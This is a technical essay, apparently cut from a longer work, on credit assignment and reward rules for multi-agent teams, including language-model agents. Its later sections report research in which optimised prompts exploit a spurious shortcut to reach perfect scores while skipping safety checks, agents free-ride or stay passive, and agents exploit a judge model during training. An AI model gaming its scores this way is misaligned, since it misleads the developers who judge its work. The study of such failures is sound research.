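If A and B are substitutes and A adds a copy of itself, the team has three interchangeable agents, which get 4 points each. A's two copies collect 8 points, and B's share falls from 6 to 4. With k copies, including the original, A collects 12k/(k + 1) points, so it can get almost all the credit by making enough copies.

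If the task needs both A and B, adding a spare copy of A lowers A's total share from 6 points to 4. Each copy gets 2 because the other can replace it, and B gets 8 because nobody can replace B. A gains if it instead divides its work between two agents that are both necessary. The task then needs three agents, and A controls two of them, so it gets 8 of the 12 points. Rewarding marginal contributions is even more vulnerable to this kind of splitting. Each of the three necessary agents receives the full 12 points, so A doubles its credit from 12 to 24.

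The same problem affects credit among organisations. In the vaccination example from Sempere's essay, a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If we count the government as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though nobody's work has changed.

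A designer can prevent this by treating all the copies that one agent controls as a single agent. That requires knowing who controls each copy, which is easy inside one company's training run but harder in an open market.

### Which outcomes are stable

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies games in which each agent chooses one or more tasks. Every task produces a value that depends on which agents chose it, and a rule divides that value among them. A Nash equilibrium is pure if every agent makes a definite choice instead of randomising.

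As before, the team's total value is the potential under marginal contributions, so the best outcome is always an equilibrium. Shapley shares also guarantee an equilibrium in these games, but with a different potential. For a task worth V to any number of agents, the potential when k agents choose it is

$$V\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1k\right).$$

In the example with tasks A and B, this potential is 12 + 6 = 18 when both agents choose A and 12 + 5 = 17 when they split up. The agents' incentives therefore favour the duplicated work, and the best outcome isn't an equilibrium.

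Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also show that Shapley shares of one value function equal marginal contributions to another. Here, the other function gives A a value of 12 with one agent and 18 with two. Agents with Shapley shares therefore behave as if the second agent on A added 6 points, although it adds nothing.

A designer looking for a better budget-balanced rule has few to choose from if the rule must guarantee an equilibrium whatever tasks exist and whichever of them each agent can choose. The paper's main theorem is that every rule with this guarantee is equivalent to a Shapley rule, possibly with weights or priorities for different agents, applied to some value function. If the rule must also be budget-balanced, that function has to be the team's actual value function.

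Giving one agent priority can fix a particular case. If agent 1 gets all 12 points whenever both agents choose A, agent 2 gets nothing there and moves to B. But if agent 2 can't do B, agent 1 stays on A for 12 points instead of moving to B for 5, and the team gets 12 when it could have 17. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a more general limit from work by Marden and Wierman. For a certain value function with diminishing returns, whatever positive weights the designer picks, there is a game in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half the best total.

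### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

Even when the best outcome is an equilibrium, agents may reach a different one. Suppose agent 1 can do a job worth 12 or a job worth 11, and agent 2 can do the same 12-point job or a job worth 1. Each job needs only one agent. The best total is 23, with agent 1 on the 11-point job and agent 2 on the 12-point job.

The incentive to duplicate work can move a team out of a bad equilibrium. If agent 1 is on the 12-point job and agent 2 is on the 1-point job, their total is 13. Rewarding marginal contributions keeps them there, because agent 1 would lose a point by moving to the 11-point job and agent 2 would add nothing by joining agent 1. Under Shapley shares, agent 2 would join agent 1 for a share of 6. Agent 1's share would fall from 12 to 6, so it would leave for the 11-point job, and the total would rise to 23.

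The price of anarchy measures this risk. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) defines it as the worst equilibrium's value divided by the best possible value, so higher is better. The paper studies tasks whose value depends only on how many agents choose them, so Shapley shares are equal.

If every task needs only one agent, equal shares and marginal contributions both guarantee at least half the best total, however many agents there are. With only two agents, a formula in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) gives a guarantee of two-thirds for equal shares but still only half for marginal contributions. So although marginal contributions can make the best outcome stable, their worst case is no better than that of equal shares.

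Paccagnan and colleagues show how to find the rule with the best guarantee by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The designer needs to know how a task's value depends on the number of agents and the largest number of agents there could be, but not which tasks each agent can choose. For tasks that need one agent, with no limit on the size of the team, the best rule gives each of k agents on a task this fraction of its value:

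$$f(k)=\frac{(k-1)!}{e-1}\left(e-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right).$$

The optimised rule gives an agent working alone the full value of its task, two agents 41.8% each and three agents 25.4% each. Equal shares would give 50% and 33.3%. The rule guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total by giving up budget balance, so two agents on the same task together receive only 84% of its value.

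The optimised rule has a better guarantee, but it doesn't give a better result in every case. In the original example, it would give two agents on A just over 5 points each, still slightly more than B offers, so both would stay on A. If B were worth 5.5, one agent would move under the optimised rule but not under equal shares.

Paccagnan and Marden compared the rules on a problem in which up to ten agents choose targets and each attempt has an 80% chance of success. A second agent on a target helps only if the first fails, so it adds much less than the first. They also simulated 100,000 random versions of the problem with ten agents and 11 targets, in which each agent had two options.

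| Rule | Guaranteed fraction of the best total | Lowest fraction in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Marginal contributions | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule did better in both columns, though the researchers designed it only to improve the first. In a separate simulation, 100 network nodes chose which popular files to store. The optimised rule did better than equal shares, both on average and in the worst cases.

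Equal shares do better when agents are complements, meaning that each additional agent adds at least as much as the one before. Paccagnan and Marden prove that, in that case, no other rule of this kind has a better guarantee. Suppose k agents on a project produce k² times its basic value, which is 1 for project X and 2.5 for project Y. Two agents would produce 4 on X and 10 on Y. If both are on X, rewarding marginal contributions gives each 4 − 1 = 3. An agent that moved to Y alone would get 2.5, so both stay. Equal shares give each only 2 on X, so one moves to Y and the other follows.

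The guarantee is still weak. For ten agents and projects of this type, the worst equilibrium can have a tenth of the best value under equal shares and a nineteenth under marginal contributions. Neither rule can do much about agents that have gathered on the wrong project if each would have to leave without the others.

### Paying from a fixed budget

Often a payer has a fixed budget and does not know how much effort the work takes. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that wants contributions from independent agents, such as people who make videos or supply data. Each agent i decides whether to join at a cost cᵢ. The platform sees who joined but not their costs. It has a budget B, cannot make negative payments, and wants to maximise the value v(S) of the group S that joins. In the basic model, v has diminishing returns, and an extra agent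 never lowers it.

The paper compares two ways of dividing the budget:

$$\text{Shapley payment}=B\,\frac{\phi_i(S)}{v(S)},\qquad \text{marginal payment}=B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

Here φᵢ(S) is the agent's Shapley value within the group that joined. Shapley payments always use the whole budget, while marginal payments may leave some of it unspent. Index, a real system from the startup Parallel, is close to this model. It pays publishers and other sources when AI agents use their work, basing the payments on estimated Shapley values.

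In this model, Shapley payments can leave a team with no pure equilibrium. An example from the proof, rescaled to whole numbers, has a budget of 60 and four agents with costs of 15, 10, 12 and 20. Working alone, they produce 20, 17, 48 and 41 points. A group produces the sum of its members' points minus any overlap between pairs, which is 2 points for agents 1 and 2, 5 for agents 2 and 3, 10 for agents 2 and 4, and 31 for agents 3 and 4.

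| Current group | Group's value | Who gains by changing | Its payment as a member | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 68 | Agent 2 joins | 10.38 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 78 | Agent 1 leaves | 14.62 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | 60 | Agent 4 joins | 20.50 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 | Agent 2 leaves | 9.50 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | 58 | Agent 1 joins | 15.38 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 78 | Agent 4 leaves | 19.62 | 20 |

After the last step, the group is back to agents 1 and 3. Anagnostides and colleagues check all 16 possible groups and find that in each one, at least one agent would gain by changing its choice. Similar examples exist however small the costs are compared with the budget.

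Here the budget stays at 60. When agent 2 joins agents 1 and 3, it increases the group's value by 10 points, but agent 1's payment falls from 17.65 to 14.62. This doesn't conflict with the guarantee for Shapley shares in the task-choice games, where the amount available to share depends on what the agents produce.

The cycle makes it impossible to predict which agents will stay, but it does little practical damage in this example. No agent in the cycle gains more than 0.5 by changing, so a switching cost of 1 would stop it. The six groups have an average value of 67, compared with a best affordable value of 78.

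Marginal payments always have a pure equilibrium if every agent's cost is below the budget. To see why, suppose agent i considers joining group S. It gains if

$$B\,\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{v(S\cup\{i\})}>c_i,$$

which rearranges to

$$v(S)<\left(1-\frac{c_i}{B}\right)v(S\cup\{i\}).$$

Each agent j already in S has a matching factor, 1 − cⱼ/B. Including these factors on both sides shows that joining is worthwhile exactly when it increases

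$$\Phi(S)=v(S)\prod_{j\in S}\left(1-\frac{c_j}{B}\right).$$

The same function rises when an agent gains by leaving a group with positive value. The proof handles groups that produce nothing separately. Since there are finitely many groups, any sequence of profitable changes must end.

In the example, marginal payments would keep agents 1 and 3 in place. Agent 2 would add 10 points to a total of 78 and receive 60 × 10/78 = 7.69, less than its cost of 10, so it would stay out. The potential gives the same result, since it is 40.8 for agents 1 and 3 and would fall to 39 if agent 2 joined.

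Anagnostides and colleagues use the price of anarchy the other way up, dividing the best affordable value by the equilibrium value, so lower is better. Let λ be the largest cost as a fraction of the budget. At any pure equilibrium under marginal payments,

$$\frac{\text{best affordable value}}{v(S)}\le\frac{2-\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

If no agent costs more than 1% of the budget, the limit is 2.01. An agent whose cost is a fraction x of the budget stays out only if it would add at most x/(1 − x) times the current value. The fractions for the members of the best affordable group add up to at most 1. When each fraction is small, diminishing returns therefore imply that the missing members would together add at most about as much as the current group already produces.

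No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose a rule treats identical contributors equally, the budget is 100, and there are 18 agents, each adding 1 point. Nine have no costs, and the other nine have costs of 10.5 each. If the nine without costs have joined, a tenth agent can receive at most 100/10 = 10, so it stays out. The platform gets 9 points, although the budget could cover the costs of all 18 agents, which total 94.5. The researchers extend the result to rules that treat agents differently.

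An equilibrium can also be hard to reach. Even when every change helps the agent that makes it, the number of changes needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The paper therefore studies coarse correlated equilibria, which are possibly random patterns of joint behaviour in which no agent would do better on average by always joining or always staying out. Agents that use common "no-regret" learning algorithms approach such patterns. For costs below half the budget, the price of anarchy in these equilibria is at most 2/(1 − 2λ), which is about 2.04 when λ is 1%.

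This guarantee covers Shapley payments as well as marginal payments. Under Shapley payments, agents may never settle on one group, but if they learn in this way, they would still produce about half the best value on average when individual costs are small. On this evidence, outcomes are less predictable under Shapley payments than under marginal payments.

The results depend heavily on diminishing returns. If two agents are both necessary, each one's marginal contribution is the group's whole value, so the marginal rule would require paying them twice the budget. The model also assumes that no agent can make the result worse. An agent in the documentation audit could make it worse by submitting false reports, and if joining took no effort, it would lose nothing by doing so. In such cases, no rule that stays within the budget and avoids negative payments can guarantee any fixed fraction of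 the best value.

Large costs are also a problem, because an agent whose cost equals the whole budget gains nothing by joining, however valuable it is. Anagnostides and colleagues handle this by choosing between two rules at random and announcing the choice before the agents decide. With probability 1/3, the agent with the highest value on its own gets the entire budget. Otherwise, the platform uses marginal payments. This guarantees at least a third of the best value on average, provided that indifferent agents do what the platform prefers.

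### Bargaining between language-model agents

Agents that bargain with each other could agree on a plan first and then divide the gains. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for self-interested language-model agents to do this through prompts and messages, without training the models.

Their simplest test is a game called Escape Room. One agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither agent wants to pull the lever for nothing. Together they can gain 9, and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. If the agent that escapes gives the other 5.5 points, both end up with 4.5.

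Before acting, the agents reason about whether their planned actions would help or harm each other. An agent whose action would help others can ask for payment, and one whose action would harm them should offer compensation. The agents then exchange messages in a fixed format, stating what they intend to do, proposing a transfer with a reason, and accepting, rejecting or countering each other's proposals. After the task, they estimate everyone's contribution from the record of what happened and negotiate the final division.

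The formula that Hua and colleagues give for this last step wrongly uses the agent's marginal contribution to the full team in place of its contribution to each smaller group. Since the Shapley weights add up to 1, the weighted average is then just the agent's contribution to the full team. In Escape Room, the formula would give each agent 9 points, for a total of 18 when only 9 are available. The 4.5-point shares come from the standard definition, which the paper also states.

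In Escape Room, DeepSeek-v3 agents consistently failed without negotiation, and ordinary negotiation helped only occasionally. Agents cooperated when they reasoned about payments before acting, but the first to secure a deal could take a disproportionate share. With the full procedure, they cooperated and divided the gains much more evenly.

In a harder test, four agents fought a boss in a role-playing game. An attack earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attention earned only 0.5, although the team needed all three. Agents concentrated on attacking under ordinary negotiation, but under the full procedure they shared the job of drawing the boss's attention and performed better. When agents reasoned about payments only before acting, the rewards for the agent that did most of this job were about 5% to 6% too low at two difficulty levels.

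These results suggest that language models can use bargaining to avoid some of the problems with fixed shares. But the bargains need enforcement. In Escape Room, an agent that has already left through the door would keep more by refusing to pay, so its partner has to trust it or rely on someone else to collect the money.

The third test, in a simulated software company called ChatDev, provides weaker evidence. Hua and colleagues compared each of six roles' share of the reward with a range estimated from that role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, well above the estimated range of 5% to 11.7%, while the programmer's 25% was below its range of 30.9% to 47.1%. The match was closer for a painting program. This comparison measures whether the shares look fair, but not whether they led the agents to write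 better software. The procedure also can't adjust rewards while the agents are working, so an agent whose job turns out harder than expected must wait until the end to ask for more.

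## Costly effort and free-riding in teams of language models

Most of the rules so far assume that the designer can see which agents worked. If effort is hidden, the designer can reward only the team's result, and an agent that slacks off saves all of its own effort but bears only part of the team's loss. Economists call this moral hazard in teams. For a language model, effort might be the time and tokens it spends checking a plan that another agent will carry out.

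### Why dividing the result discourages effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the standard account of the problem. Let eᵢ be agent i's effort, cᵢ(eᵢ) what that effort costs it, and Y the team's output. A little more effort is worthwhile for the team if it adds more output than it costs. An agent that receives a share αᵢ of the output gains only that share of the addition, so it holds back from worthwhile effort whenever

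$$\alpha_i\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i}<c_i'(e_i)<\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i}.$$

Suppose each unit of effort by either of two agents adds 12 points to the team's output, and an agent loses 6e² points by putting in e units of effort. The team's net gain is highest when each agent puts in one unit, which produces 24 points and uses up 12. If the agents split the output equally, each receives only 6 points for each unit of its own effort, so it maximizes its own net gain by putting in half a unit. Together they then produce 12 points and use up 3, so the team's net gain falls from 12 to 9.

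Dividing the output differently would not solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof of Holmstrom's theorem that no budget-balanced rule based only on output can make the best effort levels an equilibrium. Suppose such a rule existed, and output fell by a small amount, ε. Any one of the n agents could have caused the fall by working slightly less. At the best effort levels, the burden of a little extra effort equals the value of what it produces, so that agent would have saved about ε. The designer can't tell who slacked, so to deter everyone the rule must cut each agent's pay by about ε, or about nε in total. But budget-balanced payments add up to the output, so together they fall by only ε.

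The theorem doesn't apply if the team gives up some of its output. Border's example is a rule that gives each agent a fixed amount if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. In the case above, the rule could give each agent 11 points if output reaches 24, with the other 2 points going to somebody outside the team. An agent that works nets 11 − 6 = 5, and one that slacks slightly loses all 11, so every agent is pivotal. Holmstrom saw running such schemes as a role for a principal, such as a firm's owner.

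The rule also has an equilibrium in which both agents stay idle, because one agent would need 24 points' worth of effort to reach the target alone. And if luck affects output, an agent may work a little less, because doing so only slightly lowers the chance of reaching the target.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found an exception to the theorem for agents that dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, can sometimes produce the best effort while keeping the budget balanced. The contract depends on agents disliking risk, but training usually maximises an agent's average reward, which doesn't make it dislike risk.

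Breaking the budget is easy in training, because rewards are only numbers and don't have to add up to the team's output. A shared reward gives each agent the full 12 points for a unit of effort, so each would choose the level of effort that is best for the team. Holmstrom's free-riding problem returns when agents have to divide a fixed sum, for example when different companies run them and each pays for its own computing.

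### A game about warning a teammate

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turns this problem into a text game. Two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible utility, and one is unsafe. Each agent should choose the safe option with the highest utility, but only its partner can find out which option is unsafe.

The game has three main stages. In the work stage, an agent either answers a simple question of its own, earning 0.35 if correct, or pays a cost k to query its partner's case. In the warning stage, an agent that queried can post an anonymous note naming the unsafe option. In the third stage, both agents make their final decisions. A correct decision earns an agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both decisions are correct.

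In the standard version, k is 0.10. If an agent decides correctly only when its partner has warned it, one agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

At this cost, the agents' main problem is whether they can trust each other to query, because both querying is an equilibrium and so is neither querying. An agent gains only 0.05 by querying if its partner also queries and loses 0.45 if its partner doesn't, so it should query only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to do so.

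Free-riding appears when k is between 0.15 and 0.30. At 0.20, for example, each agent gets 0.45 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. But an agent whose partner queries can get 0.50 by answering its own question instead, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to query. Above 0.30, the agents do better if neither queries.

To separate the incentive from the problem of trust, Malenfant scripted the partner to cooperate and varied how much of the team's success went to the agent being tested. Success is worth 1 point in total, and the agent gets a share α of it. Querying costs the agent k, plus the 0.35 it would have earned from its own question, so it gains by querying only if α is above

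$$\alpha^*(k)=0.35+k.$$

Querying was always worthwhile for the pair, because k never exceeded 0.40. Each model made 45 decisions at each of 67 combinations of share and cost, for a total of 3,015. For each cost, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model would query half the time and compared it with the formula.

| Model | Average error in the boundary | Queries at a private loss | Queries when α is 0.05 too low | Queries when α is 0.05 above the boundary |
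|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No boundary | 70.2% | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No boundary | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly like the agents in Holmstrom's model. They never queried when it would have left them individually worse off, even though the query would have helped the pair. A share of 1, which is what a reward for marginal contribution would give here, removed the free-riding. Sol then queried every time and Nemotron 99.5% of the time.

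Claude Opus 4.8 had a small boundary error because it usually switched at about the right share. But it queried more often when the private loss was larger, so the boundary describes only part of its behaviour. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 queried more than half the time at every share and cost.

Each of the five models correctly answered at least 99.7% of separate questions about which action would earn more, so bad arithmetic does not explain this behavior. In its visible explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that it would earn more by answering its own question, then said it would not trade the partner's safety for a small private gain. These explanations match what Fable did, but they may not reveal what caused its choice.

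Fable behaved very differently when its partner wasn't scripted. In the full game at the standard cost, it queried only 26.7% of the time, and its pairs never succeeded. The scripted version made it clear that failing to query would lead to an unsafe choice, which may have influenced Fable more than its share of the reward. That Fable helped at a loss in one setting is poor evidence that it would do so in another.

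Sol moved in the opposite direction, still querying about 80% of the time in the full game at costs of 0.20 and 0.25, where an agent could gain by free-riding on a partner that queries. Its query rate fell to 70% at a cost of 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Two copies of one model might expect each other to make the same choice, in which case they should compare both querying with neither querying. Sol may also have been maximising the pair's score. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

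Larger groups make querying riskier. Every agent's case has to go well for the team to succeed, so in a group of ten an agent's query is pivotal only if all nine others query too. If the others query independently and with equal probability, each must do so more than 98.8% of the time for querying to be worthwhile, compared with 90% in a pair. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% in pairs to 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol's was still 96.0%, and its groups succeeded 68.9% of the time, about as expected for ten agents that each succeed 96% of the time.

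Malenfant also tested whether agents cooperate more when each warning shows its author's name. Across 13 open-weight models, team success was 2.6 percentage points lower with names than without, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Most of these models never succeeded with or without names, so the test is weak evidence about how showing names would affect capable agents.

### Higher scores with almost no queries

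Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Judged by team success alone, the agents might seem to have learned to cooperate.

In the standard game, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible utility. This pattern can't be detected from a single episode, but it can be from the scores of many episodes. All three of Muse's optimised prompts used it as a shortcut, telling the agents to assume that the top option was unsafe and choose the next one.

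Malenfant kept these prompts fixed and changed the relationship between utility and safety. When the unsafe option no longer depended on utility, team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-utility option was always the unsafe one, team success fell to zero because the agents kept rejecting the highest-utility option, even though it was now safe. Muse with its original prompt scored 89.1% and 100% on these two versions, so the tasks were still solvable.

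Opus reached 100% success with all three of its optimised prompts, but only one kept working in every version. That prompt made the agents query every time. The other two used the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's.

The payoffs make the shortcut attractive. The table gives the average score per agent for three strategies, assuming that there are four options, that agents answer their own questions correctly, and that the two cases are unrelated when the unsafe option is random.

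| Strategy | Top option always unsafe | Unsafe option random | Lowest option always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always query | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Never query, choose the second-highest | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Never query, choose the highest | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Where the shortcut works, it nearly doubles the score, so the optimiser followed its objective. The agents leave no worthwhile work undone there, so they aren't free-riding. A designer would be wrong, though, to assume that an agent with a perfect score was still checking its partner's case. Always querying is the best strategy only if the designer doesn't know which version the agents will face and wants to protect against the worst one.

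### How CREDIT pays for a query

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, is meant to reward queries for what they change. It still uses GEPA to propose new instructions, but changes the training cases and how it scores them.

CREDIT makes four versions of each training case, which look identical to the agents before they query. For each agent, either the option with the highest visible utility or the second-highest is unsafe, and the four versions cover every combination, so a shortcut based on visible utility must fail in some of them. For every version, CREDIT replays the whole episode with the agent querying and with the agent answering its own question instead.

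Let R(query, h) be the pair's score in version h if agent i queries, and R(a, h) the score if it gives local answer a. If the agent queries in all four versions, its credit is

$$C_i=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \min_h\bigl[R(\text{query},h)-\max_a R(a,h)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

Otherwise its credit is zero. This is a difference reward with a strict condition, because the query has to beat the best alternative in every version. The comparison includes the cost of querying and the lost 0.35, so an agent can't earn credit just by querying often.

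The condition is so strict that useful queries can earn nothing. If both agents query and use the warnings correctly, the pair's average score is 0.55. Suppose one agent answers its own question instead of querying. If its partner then decides wrongly, the score falls to 0.20, so the query added 0.35. If the partner guesses right, the score is 0.775, so the query lowered the score by 0.225. With each outcome equally likely, the query adds 0.0625 on average, but its credit is zero because CREDIT uses the worst case. A partner that always guesses one of the top two options will be right in some of the versions, so useful queries will often get zero credit.

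In the final training stage, none of Opus's three prompts earned contribution credit in validation, so their success must owe more to other parts of the method. CREDIT first teaches agents when to query, then how to report what they find, then how to use a warning, and in a fourth stage tests everything together. The query stage compares the worst score when agents query (0.55) to the worst score when they don't (0.20). This comparison favors querying even though querying doesn't help in every version.

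With CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded in all three environments. Smaller models improved less. Under the original relationship between utility and safety, OLMo-7B reached 42.2% team success with CREDIT, compared to 2.9% under ordinary GEPA. Its agents queried 99.0% of the time but often failed to report or use what they learned.

CREDIT prevents agents from dropping useful queries, but the agents it trains also query when there is no need. In replays, Opus's queries improved the score every time in the original environment, a quarter of the time when the unsafe option was random, and never when the lowest option was always unsafe. In that last environment, Opus's agents score 0.55, when they could score 1.00 by answering their own questions and choosing the top option.

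### Lazy agents that save no effort

Zhang and colleagues trained a pair of agents on mathematics problems, and the reasoning agent left much of the work to the planner. Holmstrom's model does not explain this, because the reasoning agent's reward included no penalty for effort.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A value near zero means that the next message would have been much the same without the blocked one. During training, the reasoning agent's influence approached zero and the planner's grew.

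They compared four versions of the pair on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Version | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained on the final outcome | 74.4 |
| Trained, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the full method | 78.4 |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 amounts to only three math problems, and across seven mathematics benchmarks ordinary training raised the pair's average score from 50.2 to 52.0. But a single agent trained on the outcome averaged 55.1, so adding a partner made the system worse, which is stronger evidence of a problem than the small fall. The full method raised the pair's average to 58.4.

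One cause was the training formula's division by the number of turns, T:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{T}Z_t.$$

Here Zₜ is the update that turn t would otherwise produce. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both end with the right answer, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. If Zₜ is the same in both, the shared opening gets twice as much reinforcement from the shorter conversation. Training can therefore strengthen a blank reply that ends the conversation sooner, even when a fuller reply would have worked just as well. This bias comes from the formula and would remain even if each agent had its own reward.

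Zhang and colleagues state that when the answer is wrong, the formula penalises the shorter conversation less. Their inequality implies the opposite, because the shorter conversation gets the larger update and therefore the larger penalty. The division therefore favours short conversations that succeed and long ones that fail, and its overall effect depends on how often passive conversations succeed.

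Their experiments still suggest that the division does harm. Putting it back into the full method lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3 to 47.9. Removing the reward for influence lowered it further, to 45.3. The full method also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Without this the score was 50.6, so some of the improvement over ordinary training is unrelated to laziness.

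The influence reward compares the probability of the next message with and without the message in question. A single comparison could depend on incidental wording, so the method averages over messages with similar meanings from other attempts at training problems. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't average over different groups of agents, and it measures an effect on the next message instead of the final result. The published formula subtracts the two log probabilities in an order that would reward the least influential messages. This is presumably a misprint, since both agents' influence grew under the method.

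Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding each turn for its apparent quality by adding scores from a separate model that judges mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the judge.

A passive reasoning agent can leave a planner's mistake uncorrected. In one example, the two agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, the reasoning agent returned a blank, and the pair answered 2,520. With the full method, the reasoning agent counted the letters itself, found both repetitions and reached the correct answer, 1,260. Its work was partly redundant, because a planner can usually count letters without help.

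### Two checkers who each catch 90% of faults

Redundant work is a hard case for rewards based on marginal contribution. Suppose a document contains 100 faults worth 1 point each. Checkers A and B each catch 90% of them, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 99, because B finds nine of the ten that A misses. Each checker's marginal contribution is therefore 9 points, although either would contribute 90 alone.

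Whether 9 is too little depends on the cost of a check. The table assumes A is already checking. It shows B's gain from checking, before costs, and whether B would check at each of three costs.

| Rule | B's gain from checking | Cost of 4 | Cost of 6 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the team | 9 | Check | Check | Stay out |
| Equal split, effort hidden | 4.5 | Check | Stay out | Stay out |
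| Shared reward | 9 | Check | Check | Stay out |
| Marginal contribution | 9 | Check | Check | Stay out |
| Shapley share, effort visible | 49.5 | Check | Check | Check |

Holmstrom's problem appears when a check costs 6 points. If one checker stops, the pair's output falls by 9 points, and a budget-balanced rule that depends only on output has to divide this loss between them. At least one checker therefore loses no more than 4.5 points by stopping. If a check costs between 4.5 and 9 points, no such rule gives both checkers a reason to keep working, even though the team loses more than it saves when either one stops.

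Marginal contribution and a shared reward, which gives each agent the full result, both fix this because B receives all 9 points that its work adds. The advantage of marginal credit as a training signal is that it can be less noisy. It is also much cheaper when the rewards are real payments. It pays the two checkers 18 points in total, while paying each of them the full 99 points that the work is worth would take 198.

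The low credit also discourages checks that cost more than they add. At a cost of 20, a second check would lose the team 11 points, but B would still do it for a Shapley share. If A and B are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, B's check adds nothing and deserves no credit. Rewarding marginal contribution would then favour a checker unlike A.

B's credit is too low if the designer calculates it only from runs in which A was working. Suppose A is unavailable in 5% of runs. B adds 90 points in those runs and 9 in the rest, an average of 13.05, but the designer would credit B with only 9. If a check takes effort worth 11 points, B would not check, and the team would have no backup when A failed.

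Scoring faults one by one can cause a larger error. Suppose a piece of software has 20 faults and is worth 100 points only if the checkers catch all of them. One checker succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and two succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so B adds about 70 points. B raises the chance of catching any single fault only from 90% to 99%, so a designer who gave 5 points for each fault would calculate B's marginal contribution as 9 points and might leave B out.

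Even an accurate reward can fail to train a backup if faults are rare. Suppose 1% of items contain a fault, catching one earns 100 points, and each check deducts 0.05 points. When agent A checks every item, checks by its backup, B, add an average of 0.09 points per item before the deduction, so they are worthwhile. But B is pivotal only when an item has a fault that A misses and B catches, which happens about nine times in 10,000 items. In a batch of 1,000 items, there is a 41% chance that B is never pivotal and its checks appear only to lose points.

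A designer who knows A's miss rate can give B 10 points for every fault it catches, whether or not A catches it too. The reward then depends on how often A misses faults on average, rather than on whether A missed that particular fault. B's average reward is still 0.09 points per item, but it receives a reward ten times as often. The method assumes that A and B miss faults independently, and it would reward B too much if they tended to miss the same ones. Planting extra faults in training documents would also give B more chances to learn.

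Low marginal credit can also mislead a developer who is deciding which agents to keep. If each check takes effort worth 12 points, each checker appears to reduce the team's net result by 3, because it adds only 9. Removing one checker does raise the net result, from 99 − 24 = 75 to 90 − 12 = 78. But the remaining checker's marginal contribution is then 90, so a developer who removed both because of the original figures would lose everything they caught.

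## Rewards for being selected or for influencing others

To reward an agent's marginal contribution, a designer has to estimate what the team would have achieved without that agent. It is often easier to check whether the system used the agent's answer or how much the agent changed what its teammates did. Useful agents tend to score well on both measures, but an agent can also raise either one without helping the team.

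### Paying the agent whose answer is used

Ben-Gal and Tong's two-agent router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's 20% of the time. A winner-take-all rule gives the whole reward to the agent whose answer the router picked. When agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers agent 2's reward by 0.8 points on average, because without agent 1 the router would always use agent 2's answer.

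| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Winner-take-all payment to agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
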